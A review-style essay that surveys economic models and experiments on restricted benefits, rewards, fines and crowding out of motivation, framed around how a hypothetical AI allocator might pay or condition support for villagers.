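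The villagers can check whether a charge is for noise and broken fences or is meant to reform drinkers. If the tavern pays for stronger fences and sends people home quietly, a charge for the harm should fall towards zero, whereas a charge meant to reform drinkers will probably stay the same. The villagers can also compare the drinkers with other people who cause the same trouble. If choir practice keeps the same neighbours awake for just as long, the singers should pay as much for the lost sleep as the drinkers do. Neither check is very reliable if the allocator also measures the harm, so somebody else would have to measure it.

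## Formal models: when conditions and rewards should change behaviour

The tavern charge, the food-only card and the payment for clearing channels all depend on a guess about how people will respond. Economists have modelled when a restriction should make no difference and when a reward should reduce the behaviour it pays for.

### When a restriction changes nothing

The economist Herman Southworth published the standard model of restricted transfers in 1945. *SNAP and Food Consumption* (Hoynes, McGranahan and Schanzenbach, 2015) applies it to American food stamps, now officially called SNAP. The model predicts that a food benefit has the same effect as cash on any household that would spend at least that much on food anyway.

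The average food stamp benefit was $353 a month in 2024, and the average recipient household's grocery bill was $505, according to *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026). If such a household also had $1,500 a month of its own money, it would pay $152 of the grocery bill itself and have $1,348 left for everything else. If the government sent the $353 in cash instead, the household would have $1,853, spend $505 on groceries and still have $1,348 left.

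Suppose the government stops the card from buying soda, and $45 of the bill is soda. The other $460 of groceries still comes to more than the $353 on the card, so the household can use up the card on those and buy its soda with cash. It has to separate the soda at the till, but it takes home the same groceries.

A household that wants only $250 of groceries would have $1,603 left for other things if it received cash. With the card, it has $353 that it can spend only on food, so it buys $103 more food than it wanted and has $1,500 left for everything else.

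| Household | Form of the benefit | Groceries | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants $505 of groceries | Cash | $505 | $1,348 |
| Wants $505 of groceries | Card | $505 | $1,348 |
| Wants $250 of groceries | Cash | $250 | $1,603 |
| Wants $250 of groceries | Card | $353 | $1,500 |

The general rule fits on one line:

n = y − max(0, f − t)

Here y is the household's own income, t is the transfer that buys only food, f is what the household spends on food, and n is what it has left for everything else. When f is larger than t, the budget line becomes n = y + t − f, the same as if the transfer were cash. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, give a short proof that the household then makes the same choice as it would with cash. The proof assumes that people care about how much food and how much else they end up with, but not whether the transfer or their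 own income paid for it.

In this model, a restriction that changes someone's spending always leaves them worse off, in their own judgment, than cash would. The household in the last row could have bought $353 of groceries with cash but preferred not to.

The equation also shows why a restriction matters far more to people with no other income, since nobody can spend more than their other income, y, on things the card won't buy. Most American recipients have other money, and Hastings and Shapiro found that 94% of the households in their data spent more on eligible groceries than they got in benefits. But when y is close to zero, the list of approved goods determines nearly everything a person can have. Suppose a gambler earns 60 units in wages and must pay 110 units for food and rent, both of which the card covers. He can bet the same 50 units whether the allocator gives him 100 units in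 cash or on the card. If he had no wages, he could bet only by selling goods he bought with the card.

### Money with a name on it

Real households don't seem to treat all money alike. Hoynes and colleagues thought the better studies supported Southworth's prediction, but Hastings and Shapiro found that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each benefit dollar on extra food, compared with at most 10 cents of each dollar in cash. This was true even of households for whom the card should have been as good as cash.

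They attribute this to *mental accounting*, the habit of sorting money into separate budgets by its source or purpose. In their model, each household has a default level of food spending that rises by a dollar with every dollar of benefit, and its discomfort grows in proportion to how far its spending departs from that default. After fitting the model to shopping records, they calculated that a household would give up 0.84% of its monthly consumption, or about $16 for the household with $1,853, to avoid the discomfort of straying $100 from its default.

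The same habit could explain why purchases of excluded drinks fell by about 12% when ten states barred people from buying them with food stamps in 2026. Frisvold and Lozano Rojas (2026), in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, add that a ban may work partly as a label, by changing what people think the money should be spent on. If so, an allocator might get much of the effect of a food-only card by calling the grant "food money" without enforcing any limit on spending. The household that wants only $250 of groceries could then spend the rest as it liked.

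Mental accounting explains how a restriction could work but isn't a reason to have one. Allcott and colleagues add two reasons to their model. One is paternalist, since people may drink more soda than is good for them by their own standards. The other is an externality, since the government pays most of recipients' medical bills. They calculate that about 70% of the benefit of a national ban comes from lower health costs, but warn that this depends on much shakier numbers than their estimate of the fall in purchases.

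### What people learn from the offer of a reward

Rewards have a simple standard model too. A villager clears the channels if the payment, plus what the work is worth to her for its own sake, exceeds what her afternoon is worth to her. If the work is worth 30 units to her and her afternoon 20, she goes anyway, and paying her changes nothing. If her afternoon is worth 40, any payment above 10 will bring her out. The model assumes that payment adds to people's existing motives without changing them, so a larger payment can never bring out fewer people. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption, and much of the later theory concerns what happens without it.

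One way it can fail is that people learn something from the offer. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, consider a payer who knows more about a task than the person who would do it. If the villager knew everything, she would work whenever

θ(V + b) ≥ c

where θ is the chance that her work succeeds, V is what success is worth to her, b is the bonus she gets if it succeeds, and c is what the work costs her in effort. In fact only the payer knows c. The villager has a hint about it, σ, perhaps from a neighbour who walked past the channel, and she also sees the size of the bonus. So she compares θ(V + b) with her best estimate of c given both σ and b. A larger bonus raises the left side of the comparison, but it may raise her estimate of the cost as well.

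Suppose θ is 0.8 and V is 50. The work would take the villager 20 units of effort if the silt is light and 50 if it is heavy, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She expects to spend 35 units, which is less than 0.8 × 50 = 40, so she would work without a bonus. The allocator then offers a bonus of 20. If it offers bonuses only when the silt is heavy, she now expects to spend 50 units. She still works, because 0.8 × (50 + 20) = 56. But if the allocator later withdraws the bonus while she still expects heavy silt, she stays at home, because 50 is more than 40.

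It may seem odd that the allocator offered a bonus to someone who was willing to work unpaid. It did so because it couldn't see her hint. Bénabou and Tirole write the payer's expected gain as

θ × [1 − G(σ*(b) | c)] × (W − b)

W is what success is worth to the payer, and σ*(b) is the least encouraging hint on which the villager would still work for a bonus of b. G is the chance that her hint is worse than that when the true cost is c, so the square bracket is the chance that she turns up. A payer who knows the silt is heavy is willing to pay more, because the villager may have heard that it is. The villager can work this out, so she takes a generous bonus as a sign that the silt is heavy.

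In the model's equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, a larger bonus still produces more work while it lasts. Otherwise, the payer would save money by offering the smaller one. The damage comes after the payments stop, or in similar unpaid tasks. Threats can backfire in the same way. A child who concludes from his parents' strict ban that smoking must be enjoyable will be more tempted when they can't catch him.

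An allocator that learns from records could wrongly infer that large rewards reduce effort. Payers offer the largest rewards where people are least willing to work, so high rewards and low effort will often appear together, even if the rewards are helping.

The argument also applies when the payer's private knowledge is about the person. If an allocator offers bonuses only to villagers it considers bad at digging, they can infer its opinion from the offer. According to Bénabou and Tirole, this kind of crowding out requires the payer to know something relevant that the other person doesn't, and to be more likely to offer rewards when that knowledge is discouraging. If the payer tends to reward promising people instead, an offer is encouraging. Neither effect should influence a villager who has cleared the channels for twenty years, because she knows more about silt than the allocator does.

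An AI system with ten years of records on everybody would meet the requirement of superior knowledge far more often than a caseworker would. If it also set a separate bonus for each person, each bonus would reveal how the system had assessed that person, while a flat rate for the whole village would reveal at most how it had assessed the job.

Unconditional payments can also signal the payer's confidence in the recipient. In a version of the model where the payer can add a fixed sum, a confident payer may hand over money up front, because a payer who expected the recipient to fail couldn't afford to. It is less clear that this would work for an allocator, because the signal is convincing only if the payer has something to lose, and the allocator is giving away resources it doesn't own.

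### What the neighbours learn from a good deed

A reward can also spoil what other people conclude from the work. If a villager clears the channels unpaid, her neighbours think well of her, but if everyone knows that the work pays 100 units, they can't tell whether she came for the village or for the money. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, suppose that each person chooses how much to do so as to get the most from

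(v + g × r) × a − C(a) + p × E(v | a, r) − q × E(g | a, r)

The symbols, relabelled here for ease of reading, are:

- a: how much the person contributes, at a personal cost of C(a)
- r: the reward for each unit contributed
- v and g: how much the person cares about the cause and about money, which other people can't observe
- E(v | a, r) and E(g | a, r): other people's best estimates of v and g once they know the contribution and the reward
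- p and q: how much the person wants to look public-spirited, and to avoid looking greedy

With no reward, a contribution is good evidence of v. As r rises, contributions depend more and more on g, so observers give a good deed less credit. Under some convenient assumptions (v and g follow bell curves and are unrelated, the cost is half the square of a, and nobody minds looking greedy), the average contribution is

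average v + average g × r + p ÷ (1 + d × r²)

where d is the variance of g divided by the variance of v, so it is large when people differ more in their love of money than in their public spirit. The first two terms are the ordinary motives, which grow with the reward. The last is the motive of looking good, which shrinks as the reward grows. The table uses one set of values with which Bénabou and Tirole drew a graph: an average v of 4, an average g of 3, a p of 44 and a d of 0.04. They are not estimates of anything.

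| Reward per unit | From ordinary motives | From wanting to look good | Average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 42.8 |
| 7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 34.0 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 13 | 43.0 | 5.7 | 48.7 |

A reward of 1 raises the village's contributions slightly, but a reward of 7 lowers them by about a sixth, and they return to their starting level only when the reward reaches nearly 13. When p is zero, the dip disappears and contributions rise steadily from 4. If people do mind looking greedy, contributions can start to fall with the first unit of reward.

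A reward may change who turns up even when it doesn't change how many do. It draws in villagers who care more about money and can drive away some who care more about the channels. That might matter to an allocator that expects to run out of money one day.

This version doesn't require the payer to have special knowledge, so it applies to the woman with twenty years' experience as well as to a newcomer. It requires an audience, but Bénabou and Tirole point out that people can be their own audience. People remember what they did better than why they did it, and someone who later wonders whether she is generous will find less reassurance in work she was paid for. An allocator therefore can't avoid the problem just by paying everyone in secret.

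### The presence of a reward and its size

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes leave the psychology open and ask how the loss of motivation varies with the reward. They write a person's unpaid motive for contributing as

λ × (1 + κ + δ × r)

where λ is the strength of that motive when nobody is paying, and r is again the reward per unit. The term κ applies only if there is a reward at all, and it is the same for a reward of 1 or 100. The term δ measures the further change with each unit of reward. (These are also relabelled.) If κ is negative, there is *categorical crowding out*, caused by the mere presence of a reward. If δ is negative, there is *marginal crowding out*, which depends on its size. Either can be positive, in which case the reward strengthens people's own motives. If both are zero, we are back at separability.

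The person's total reason to contribute one more unit is then

φ + r + λ × (1 + κ + δ × r)

where φ is her own share of the public benefit. Suppose φ is 5, λ is 10, κ is −0.3 and δ is zero. Without a reward the sum is 15. A reward of 1 takes it down to 13, because the reward adds 1 and its presence removes 3. At 3 the person is back to 15, and beyond that the reward works as an economist would expect. Now let κ be zero and δ be −0.05. Each unit of reward then adds only half a unit of motivation, and small rewards are weak but harmless. If δ were −0.2, each unit would remove twice what it added, and no reward of any size would help.

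When a reward works less well than expected, an allocator needs to know which kind of crowding is responsible. If the crowding is categorical, it should pay a large enough reward or none. If it is marginal and mild, the allocator might need to pay more than it had planned. Both effects are proportional to λ, so crowding reduces motivation most in people whose own motives are strongest. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both effects from one laboratory experiment with German students. The presence of a bonus removed about 21% of the effect of the students' social motives, and each further unit of bonus had about 26% less effect than it would have had on purely selfish players.

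### An illustrative model of effort

In an invented example, a villager puts in 10 units of effort a month with no reward. Each unit of reward adds 2 units of effort, but offering any reward at all lowers effort by 3, an effect called categorical crowding out. A reward of 1 yields 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 units of effort, and a reward of 2 yields 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. The reward raises effort above the original 10 only if it is larger than 1.5.

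Whether the 3 units return after the allocator withdraws the reward depends on why they disappeared. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish motives that respond to the situation from motives that have changed for good. In their own example, they ate more pasta after moving to Italy, and what they ate back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would show whether their tastes had changed.

| Reward | Effort while it lasts | Effort afterwards, if the motive returns | Effort afterwards, if it doesn't |
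| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

An allocator that maximised measured effort would choose the largest reward available to it, or none if that reward was 1.5 or less. It would have to test large rewards to discover this. If it started at zero and tried a reward of 0.5, effort would fall to 8, and it might give up on rewards altogether.

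The more worrying mistakes involve the loss that persists after a reward ends. Suppose the allocator pays a reward of 2 for six months and then stops. It gains 6 units of effort over those six months but loses 3 a month afterwards, so by the third month after stopping, total effort is lower than if it had never paid. If it judged the scheme by the first six months alone, it would count it a success. It might also test the reward by suspending it for a month. Effort would fall from 11 to 7, and the allocator would conclude that the reward was worth 4 units a month, although it is worth only 1 compared with never having started. An allocator that looked further ahead would foresee the lasting loss from stopping and would keep paying indefinitely. That maximises effort but leaves the villagers reliant on a payment they once did without.

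A reward can also reduce effort that the allocator doesn't measure. Suppose the villager also spends 5 units a month on unrecorded work, such as mending a neighbour's gate or reporting a crack in the sluice, and this falls to 3 once the allocator starts paying for clearing. With a reward of 2, measured effort rises from 10 to 11, but total effort falls from 15 to 14. The quality of the paid work may fall too. Bénabou and Tirole mention that people who are paid to solve problems tend to pick easier ones, and a villager paid by the hour has a similar incentive to choose the shadiest stretch of channel.

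### Numbers the models can't supply

The drop of 3 is invented. It could as easily have been zero, or 0.3, in which case nearly any reward would have worked. An allocator can use models like these to identify what it needs to find out, such as whether recipients have other income, whether it knows something they don't, whether their neighbours are watching, and whether a lost motive comes back. The models can't show how often a reward backfires in practice. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments, most of which found some crowding out, and are still cautious about that question. Nearly all the experiments involve sharing or cooperation, where people have generous motives to lose, so they provide little evidence about cleaning hotel rooms for a wage. Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to separate those motives from everything else that affects what people do.

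The models can't establish whether the allocator may steer anybody, because they take the payer's aim as given. In Bénabou and Tirole's equation, W is the value of success to the payer, whether success means keeping a field downstream from flooding or filling a church. The equation would help the allocator set the right bonus in either case.

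## Crowding-out experiments: what rewards and fines do to existing motivation

Psychologists have argued since at least 1971 that paying people to do something they enjoy can make them do less of it. Researchers have tested the idea well over a hundred times, with conflicting results, partly because they define crowding out differently. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) explain in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that economists look for a fall in the behaviour while the reward is on offer, whereas psychologists look for a fall after it ends. An allocator that paid villagers to clear the irrigation channels for one season would have to consider both effects.

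### Paying people for things they enjoy

The standard experiment uses a task that people already like, such as solving puzzles, because people who dislike a task have no enjoyment to lose. Madrian describes the usual design in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. Researchers invite people to two sessions. At the start of the first, they tell a randomly chosen group that it will earn, say, $1 for each puzzle, and at the start of the second, they tell that group that the pay has ended. A comparison group never earns anything. Researchers look for lost motivation in the second session because, in the first, the money may make people work more even if it reduces their enjoyment. Many psychologists also include a free-choice period, when people can continue with the puzzles or do something else, and record how long they continue.

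*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in a task reduced how much people did it when they were later free to choose (d = −0.40). So did rewards for finishing the task (d = −0.36) and for doing it well (d = −0.28).

These numbers are the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose people who never earned anything spend an average of five minutes of a free period on puzzles, with a standard deviation of two and a half minutes. An effect of −0.40 would mean that people who used to earn money spend four minutes on average. That drop is noticeable, but if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who used to earn money would still carry on for longer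 about 39% of the time.

The effects on people's reported interest in the task were less than half as large. Prizes and money reduced motivation more in children than in students, and praise increased it by about a third of a standard deviation. This suggests that an allocator should thank the villagers whether or not it pays them.

Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce doubt that the evidence is as strong as it looks. They reviewed more than 100 tests and found that the typical one had about 15 people in each group. With groups that small, a true effect of −0.40 would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, and only when chance made it look nearly twice as large. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published average will exaggerate the harm.

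None of the tests reported time spent, output and speed together, although these can support different conclusions. Someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time looks less motivated if we measure time spent, but more productive if we measure speed. Time spent is arguably the right measure of whether people still want to do the task, but an allocator that needs clear channels will care more about output.

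In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce recruited people who had volunteered to taste and rate biscuits with no reward except more biscuits. The volunteers didn't know they were in a study. Some learned at the first session that they would earn 75 cents for each biscuit, and they rated 62% more biscuits than the unpaid group. When the pay stopped without warning, they still rated slightly more than the unpaid group and worked faster, but their ratings seemed sloppier, which may have been retaliation. Another group knew from the start that only the first session would be paid, and its performance didn't suffer either.

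The sloppy ratings fit a broader pattern. Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, combined 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people. People's own motivation predicted the quality of their work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Motivation was also a weaker predictor of performance when the reward depended directly on performance. These are correlations, so they don't prove that pay makes people careless. Still, an allocator that pays villagers for the hours they spend in the channels should probably also check how deep they dig.

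### Do incentives work at all?

Publication bias in economics runs the other way. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of whether money improves school grades, work or performance in games, or encourages charitable acts such as giving blood. Converted to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are zero if the incentive makes no difference, the estimates averaged 0.046.

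They then checked whether the less precise estimates tended to be larger. This is a sign of selective publication, because a noisy experiment needs a big effect to reach statistical significance. By one of their methods, significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. After they corrected for this bias, the average effect fell to about 0.02. If half the people in an experiment get the incentive, that equals about 0.04 on the scale that Deci, Koestner and Ryan used. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found effects roughly ten times as large in the opposite direction, but they measured what happens after the reward ends. Cala and colleagues also point out that no meta-analysis in psychology had corrected for publication bias.

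This result fits neither standard economics nor the theory of crowding out. Standard economics predicts that money will improve performance, but it barely does. The theory of crowding out predicts that money will work worst on enjoyable tasks, but before correction the average effect was larger for appealing tasks (0.069) than for unappealing ones (0.025). Larger rewards did no better than smaller ones. Laboratory experiments showed a small effect of about 0.07 after correction, and field experiments showed almost none.

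An allocator shouldn't conclude from an average effect close to zero that offering 100 units for an afternoon's digging would bring nobody to the channels. The average could be close to zero because incentives do nothing, or because their pull roughly cancels the motivation they destroy. The tasks also differ a great deal. A pupil who wants the money for a better grade may not know how to earn one, whereas a villager knows how to use a shovel. In the biscuit experiment, pay raised output by more than half, so the effect on a simple task can be far from the average.

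### A fine for late parents

The best-known example of crowding out is a fine for picking children up late. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private nurseries in Haifa that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen nurseries charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. After twelve weeks the six nurseries dropped the fine, announcing the change only with a notice on the board. The table shows averages of the study's figures for each group.

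| Late arrivals per nursery per week | Six nurseries with the fine | Four nurseries without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The usual explanation, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise it, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, and so crowded out their reasons for being punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, which doesn't assume that parents felt any less obliged to be on time. The contract didn't specify what would happen to latecomers, so parents who kept coming late risked something unpleasant, such as losing their place. Parents learned from the fine that the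 worst consequence was paying 10 shekels. They still knew that after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If the fine weakened parents' sense of obligation, an allocator should hesitate to fine villagers who miss their turn at the channels. If it reassured parents that nothing worse would happen, the allocator could fine people safely as long as it also said what would happen to those who kept missing turns. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also tested only one small fine, less than 1% of the monthly fee, and the researchers accept that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

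More lateness isn't necessarily a failure, either. As with the tavern charge, a fine that covers the harm to the teachers would be fair even if parents were happy to pay it. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so 10 shekels would have paid for the extra time. But the money went to the nursery's owner, so the teachers stayed late twice as often without being paid for it.

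### Blood, vaccines and cigarettes

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss made blood donation the standard example of an act that money might spoil. In *The Gift Relationship* he compared Britain's unpaid donors with America's largely paid ones. He argued that payment gives donors a reason to hide illnesses, raises the cost of each unit through waste and administration, and leaves people less free to give out of regard for strangers. He didn't predict that payment would reduce the amount of blood, though it's commonly believed that he did.

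Niza and colleagues could pool only five randomised trials, with incentives worth $3 to $15. They estimated that if 10 in 100 people would give blood without an incentive, about 12 in 100 would with one, with a plausible range of 9 to 15. They concluded that incentives don't work and so waste money, as Titmuss feared. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because the trials were too few to rule out either no effect or a useful one.

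Another review from the same year included more recent field studies and was much more favourable to incentives. One of its authors, the economist Mario Macis, reports that 18 of the 19 incentives it covered increased donations, and that more valuable rewards had larger effects where researchers compared them. The studies that checked found no loss of safety. The only reward that failed was a free cholesterol test, which had been among the most popular when researchers asked donors what they would like. An allocator that relied on questionnaires could easily choose rewards that don't work.

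Several field studies followed blood donors after the reward had ended. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer found that lottery tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, and that donations didn't drop afterwards. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) studied Italy, where some donors can take a paid day off work. They found that people kept giving more often even when they no longer qualified for the day off. Habit could explain this, but it is still the opposite of crowding out.

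The most thorough test of the wider moral worry comes from Sweden. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,019 people from an earlier trial, 1,131 of whom had been offered 200 kronor, about $24, to have a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. The offer raised uptake by four percentage points. The researchers then looked for the damage Sandel and others had predicted. People who had received the offer were no less likely to have an unpaid second or third dose, to have a flu jab or to give blood. They felt just as strong a moral duty to get vaccinated, trusted the health authorities as much, and were no more likely to say they had felt forced. The study was large enough to rule out harm of 0.2 standard deviations or more on every measure, but not smaller harm.

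Giving blood helps other people, and vaccination partly does. Quitting smoking mainly helps the smoker, so paying for it is closer to paternalism, although smokers who sign up have agreed to be steered. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes a review of 19 trials in which payments helped people quit for as long as the payments lasted. At follow-up, the people who had been paid were doing no better or worse than the others, though in the largest trial they were still ahead after 15 months. Nine trials of payments for weight loss also found no difference after the payments stopped. An allocator that paid the gambler to stay out of the betting shop might therefore keep him out while it paid, without making his gambling worse afterwards, though these results may not apply to gambling.

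### What happens when payments stop

Three recent studies tested the worry more directly, and at first sight they disagree.

*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments with 500 Swiss students. One student played an employer and offered a wage. Another played a worker, who could accept it and then choose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit above the first cost the worker 7. A selfish worker would take the wage and choose 1, but many workers repaid a generous wage with more effort. In some rounds the employer could add a fine or a bonus of up to 80 points, which was enough to give a selfish worker a reason to choose an effort of 12, which cost 77 points, but not 13, which cost 84.

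The incentives raised effort when strangers played each other, though by less than the theory predicted. When a contract made a higher level of effort pay best, about three-quarters of workers chose exactly that level and almost none gave more. The researchers then removed the incentives and compared these workers with others who had never had any.

| Who played | Effort after incentives ended | Effort with no incentives at any stage | Statistically clear difference? |
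| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers who started with incentives | 1.84 | 4.24 | Yes |
| Strangers who started with plain wages | 2.98 | 4.15 | No |
| The same pair throughout, starting with plain wages | 12.55 | 16.91 | Yes |

Among the pairs who stayed together, effort returned to its original level after the incentives ended. Pairs who never had incentives had kept building trust, and their effort had reached nearly 17. Without the incentives, the first group would have improved too.

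Most of the damage came from the employers, who offered lower wages after the incentives ended. Workers responded with less effort. Those who gave more than the minimum still responded to a good wage with about as much extra effort as before, but in the groups that started with incentives, more workers gave only the minimum at any given wage. An allocator could start the same decline if it learns from its records that villagers do little without a bonus and trims their shares in response. Fixing the unconditional part of each share by a rule the allocator can't change would prevent most of this effect.

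Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, found more encouraging results for payments that reward people for looking after land, water or forest that others depend on. These payments are the closest parallel in this literature to paying villagers to clear channels. The researchers combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use such resources made 44,540 decisions in conservation games. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted, and after they stopped, people conserved no less than they would have without the payments. The payments worked better when the conservation benefited local people than when it benefited outsiders. The researchers warn that such games have design weaknesses and may not predict what people do on their own land.

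*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) did find crowding out in Senegal. The researchers gave 2,058 people real money and let them donate some of it to a public good. Everyone played once with a private reward for donating and once without, in random order. The reward grew with the donation, but only up to a threshold. Giving beyond the threshold earned nothing extra, so on the standard theory the reward shouldn't make someone who would have given more than that anyway give less. But people who gave more than the threshold without a reward gave 13% less, on average, when there was one. In the village, a woman who clears channels on ten afternoons a year might cut back to about nine if the allocator started paying for the first four.

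The drop in giving among generous people was much larger when the rewarded game came second than when it came first. Chance variation should not produce this difference, since people who give unusually much in one game will tend to give less in another, whichever comes first. Lancker and colleagues found no strong decline when the reward came first, and they infer that the effect largely fades once the reward has gone. The Senegalese experiment therefore mostly agrees with the conservation studies about what happens after payments stop. Its additional finding is that payments can do harm while they last, among people who were already giving generously.

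The Swiss experiments are then the exception, perhaps because they involved employers. In Senegal the researchers set the reward, so there was no employer who could lose trust and become less generous.

### Why the results differ

Rewards and fines can only crowd out motivation that people already have. Lottery tickets worked best on less motivated blood donors, and the reward in Senegal did most harm among the largest donors, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model predicts. An allocator would therefore do better to pay people to clear stretches of channel that nobody clears now than to start paying the woman who has cleared hers for twenty years.

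The size of the reward matters less consistently. Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* that only the more valuable rewards brought in more blood in Argentina. Cala and colleagues found no advantage for larger rewards, but they compared experiments that differed in many other ways. The Argentine study is better evidence on this point because it varied the reward within one experiment. It suggests that a token payment can waste money, but not that it does harm.

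How people interpret the money may matter more. Macis suggests that blood donors see a T-shirt or a gift card as thanks rather than payment, especially since they usually get it just for turning up. In Granada, *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation* tested a reward that donors couldn't keep. The organisers promised a gift, such as a day's food, to children in poor countries for each attempt to give blood. Donations rose by about 5% across 344 blood drives, and repeated offers strengthened the effect. By contrast, in the Swiss experiments, presenting the same incentive as a fine rather than a bonus made no reliable difference to effort. An allocator could copy the Granada design by paying for repairs to the village school whenever enough people turned up at the channels.

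The effect of a reward or fine may also depend on whether whoever sets it stands to gain. The Swiss employers kept whatever they didn't pay out and profited from the workers' effort, so a worker had some reason to see a fine as a trick. A blood service has no such motive, and neither does an allocator that keeps nothing for itself. This is only a guess, because the Swiss game also differs from a blood drive in nearly every other way.

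Surprise is easier to avoid, because an allocator that plans to pay for only one season can say so on the first day. By contrast, the biscuit tasters lost their pay without warning and seem to have become careless, and the Haifa nurseries dropped their fine without giving a reason.

### Twenty weeks and a lifetime

The evidence is fairly reassuring about a modest payment for a single act, but much less informative about an allocator that people depend on for life. The Swiss sessions lasted two hours, the nursery study lasted 20 weeks, and the Swedish researchers did their last survey about a year after the offer. Lancker and colleagues mention a study that found no lasting effect six years after a payment scheme ended, which is a long follow-up for this kind of research but still much shorter than a lifetime.

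The stakes were also low. A Swede who turned down the $24 lost very little, so it isn't surprising that the offer didn't make people feel forced. A landless villager whose whole income depends on an afternoon in the channels might answer the same survey question differently, but no ethics committee would let researchers put her in that position to test this.

Most of these experiments also attach a reward or fine to only one act. The Swedish vaccine payment didn't spill over into flu jabs or blood donation, but people still had plenty of unpaid ways to be decent. An allocator could attach rewards or fines to clearing channels, visiting the sick, finishing school and keeping the noise down, all at once and for everyone. A villager would then have few ways left to show her neighbours, or herself, that she would have done these things anyway. We can't infer from one vaccine payment how that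 would affect her.

Permanent payments also make crowding out harder to detect, because the standard test requires stopping the payments. If the allocator never stops paying, and there is no similar village outside the scheme for comparison, nobody will see how much motivation has survived until the scheme fails.

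## Trials and natural experiments: benefits with and without conditions

People who fail a condition on a school grant, a food benefit or health insurance can lose something they depend on, unlike the Swedes who were offered $24 for a vaccination. For these programmes, it therefore matters who failed the condition and what happened to them, as well as whether the condition changed behaviour.

### Schoolgirls in Malawi

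The clearest comparison of cash with and without conditions comes from southern Malawi, reported by the economists Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler in *Cash or Condition?* (2011). They followed about 2,300 never-married girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were in school at the start. A lottery decided which areas would get cash and on what terms. For two years, families in the chosen areas received about $10 a month on average, part of which went directly to the girl. In some areas the money came only if she had attended at least 80% of school days the month before, while in others it came regardless of attendance.

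| Compared with girls who got no cash | Cash only if she attended school | Cash regardless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms in school, out of six | 0.54 more | 0.23 more |
| English reading test | 0.14 standard deviations higher | No gain |
| Ever pregnant | No clear change | 27% less likely |
| Ever married | No clear change | 44% less likely |

The condition more than doubled the effect of the money on schooling, as its designers wanted, and the girls learned more English. But the unconditional money did far more to prevent early marriage and pregnancy, and that effect came entirely from girls who had left school. These girls kept their payments, whereas a girl who dropped out under the condition lost hers just when she may have had most reason to look for a husband to support her.

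So the girls who lost support were the ones at greatest risk of early marriage and pregnancy. Whether that counts against the condition depends on its purpose. If the purpose was schooling, it doesn't, because the money had failed to keep those girls in class. But if the condition was meant to improve the welfare of teenage girls, it withdrew help from those who most needed it. An allocator that tracked only attendance would have chosen the condition and missed the early marriages.

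The trial also complicates the objection to paternalism, which is stronger for older recipients. Requiring a girl of 13 to go to school is hardly controversial, because adults make many decisions for children of that age. It is harder to justify requiring a woman of 21 to attend school before her family can have $10.

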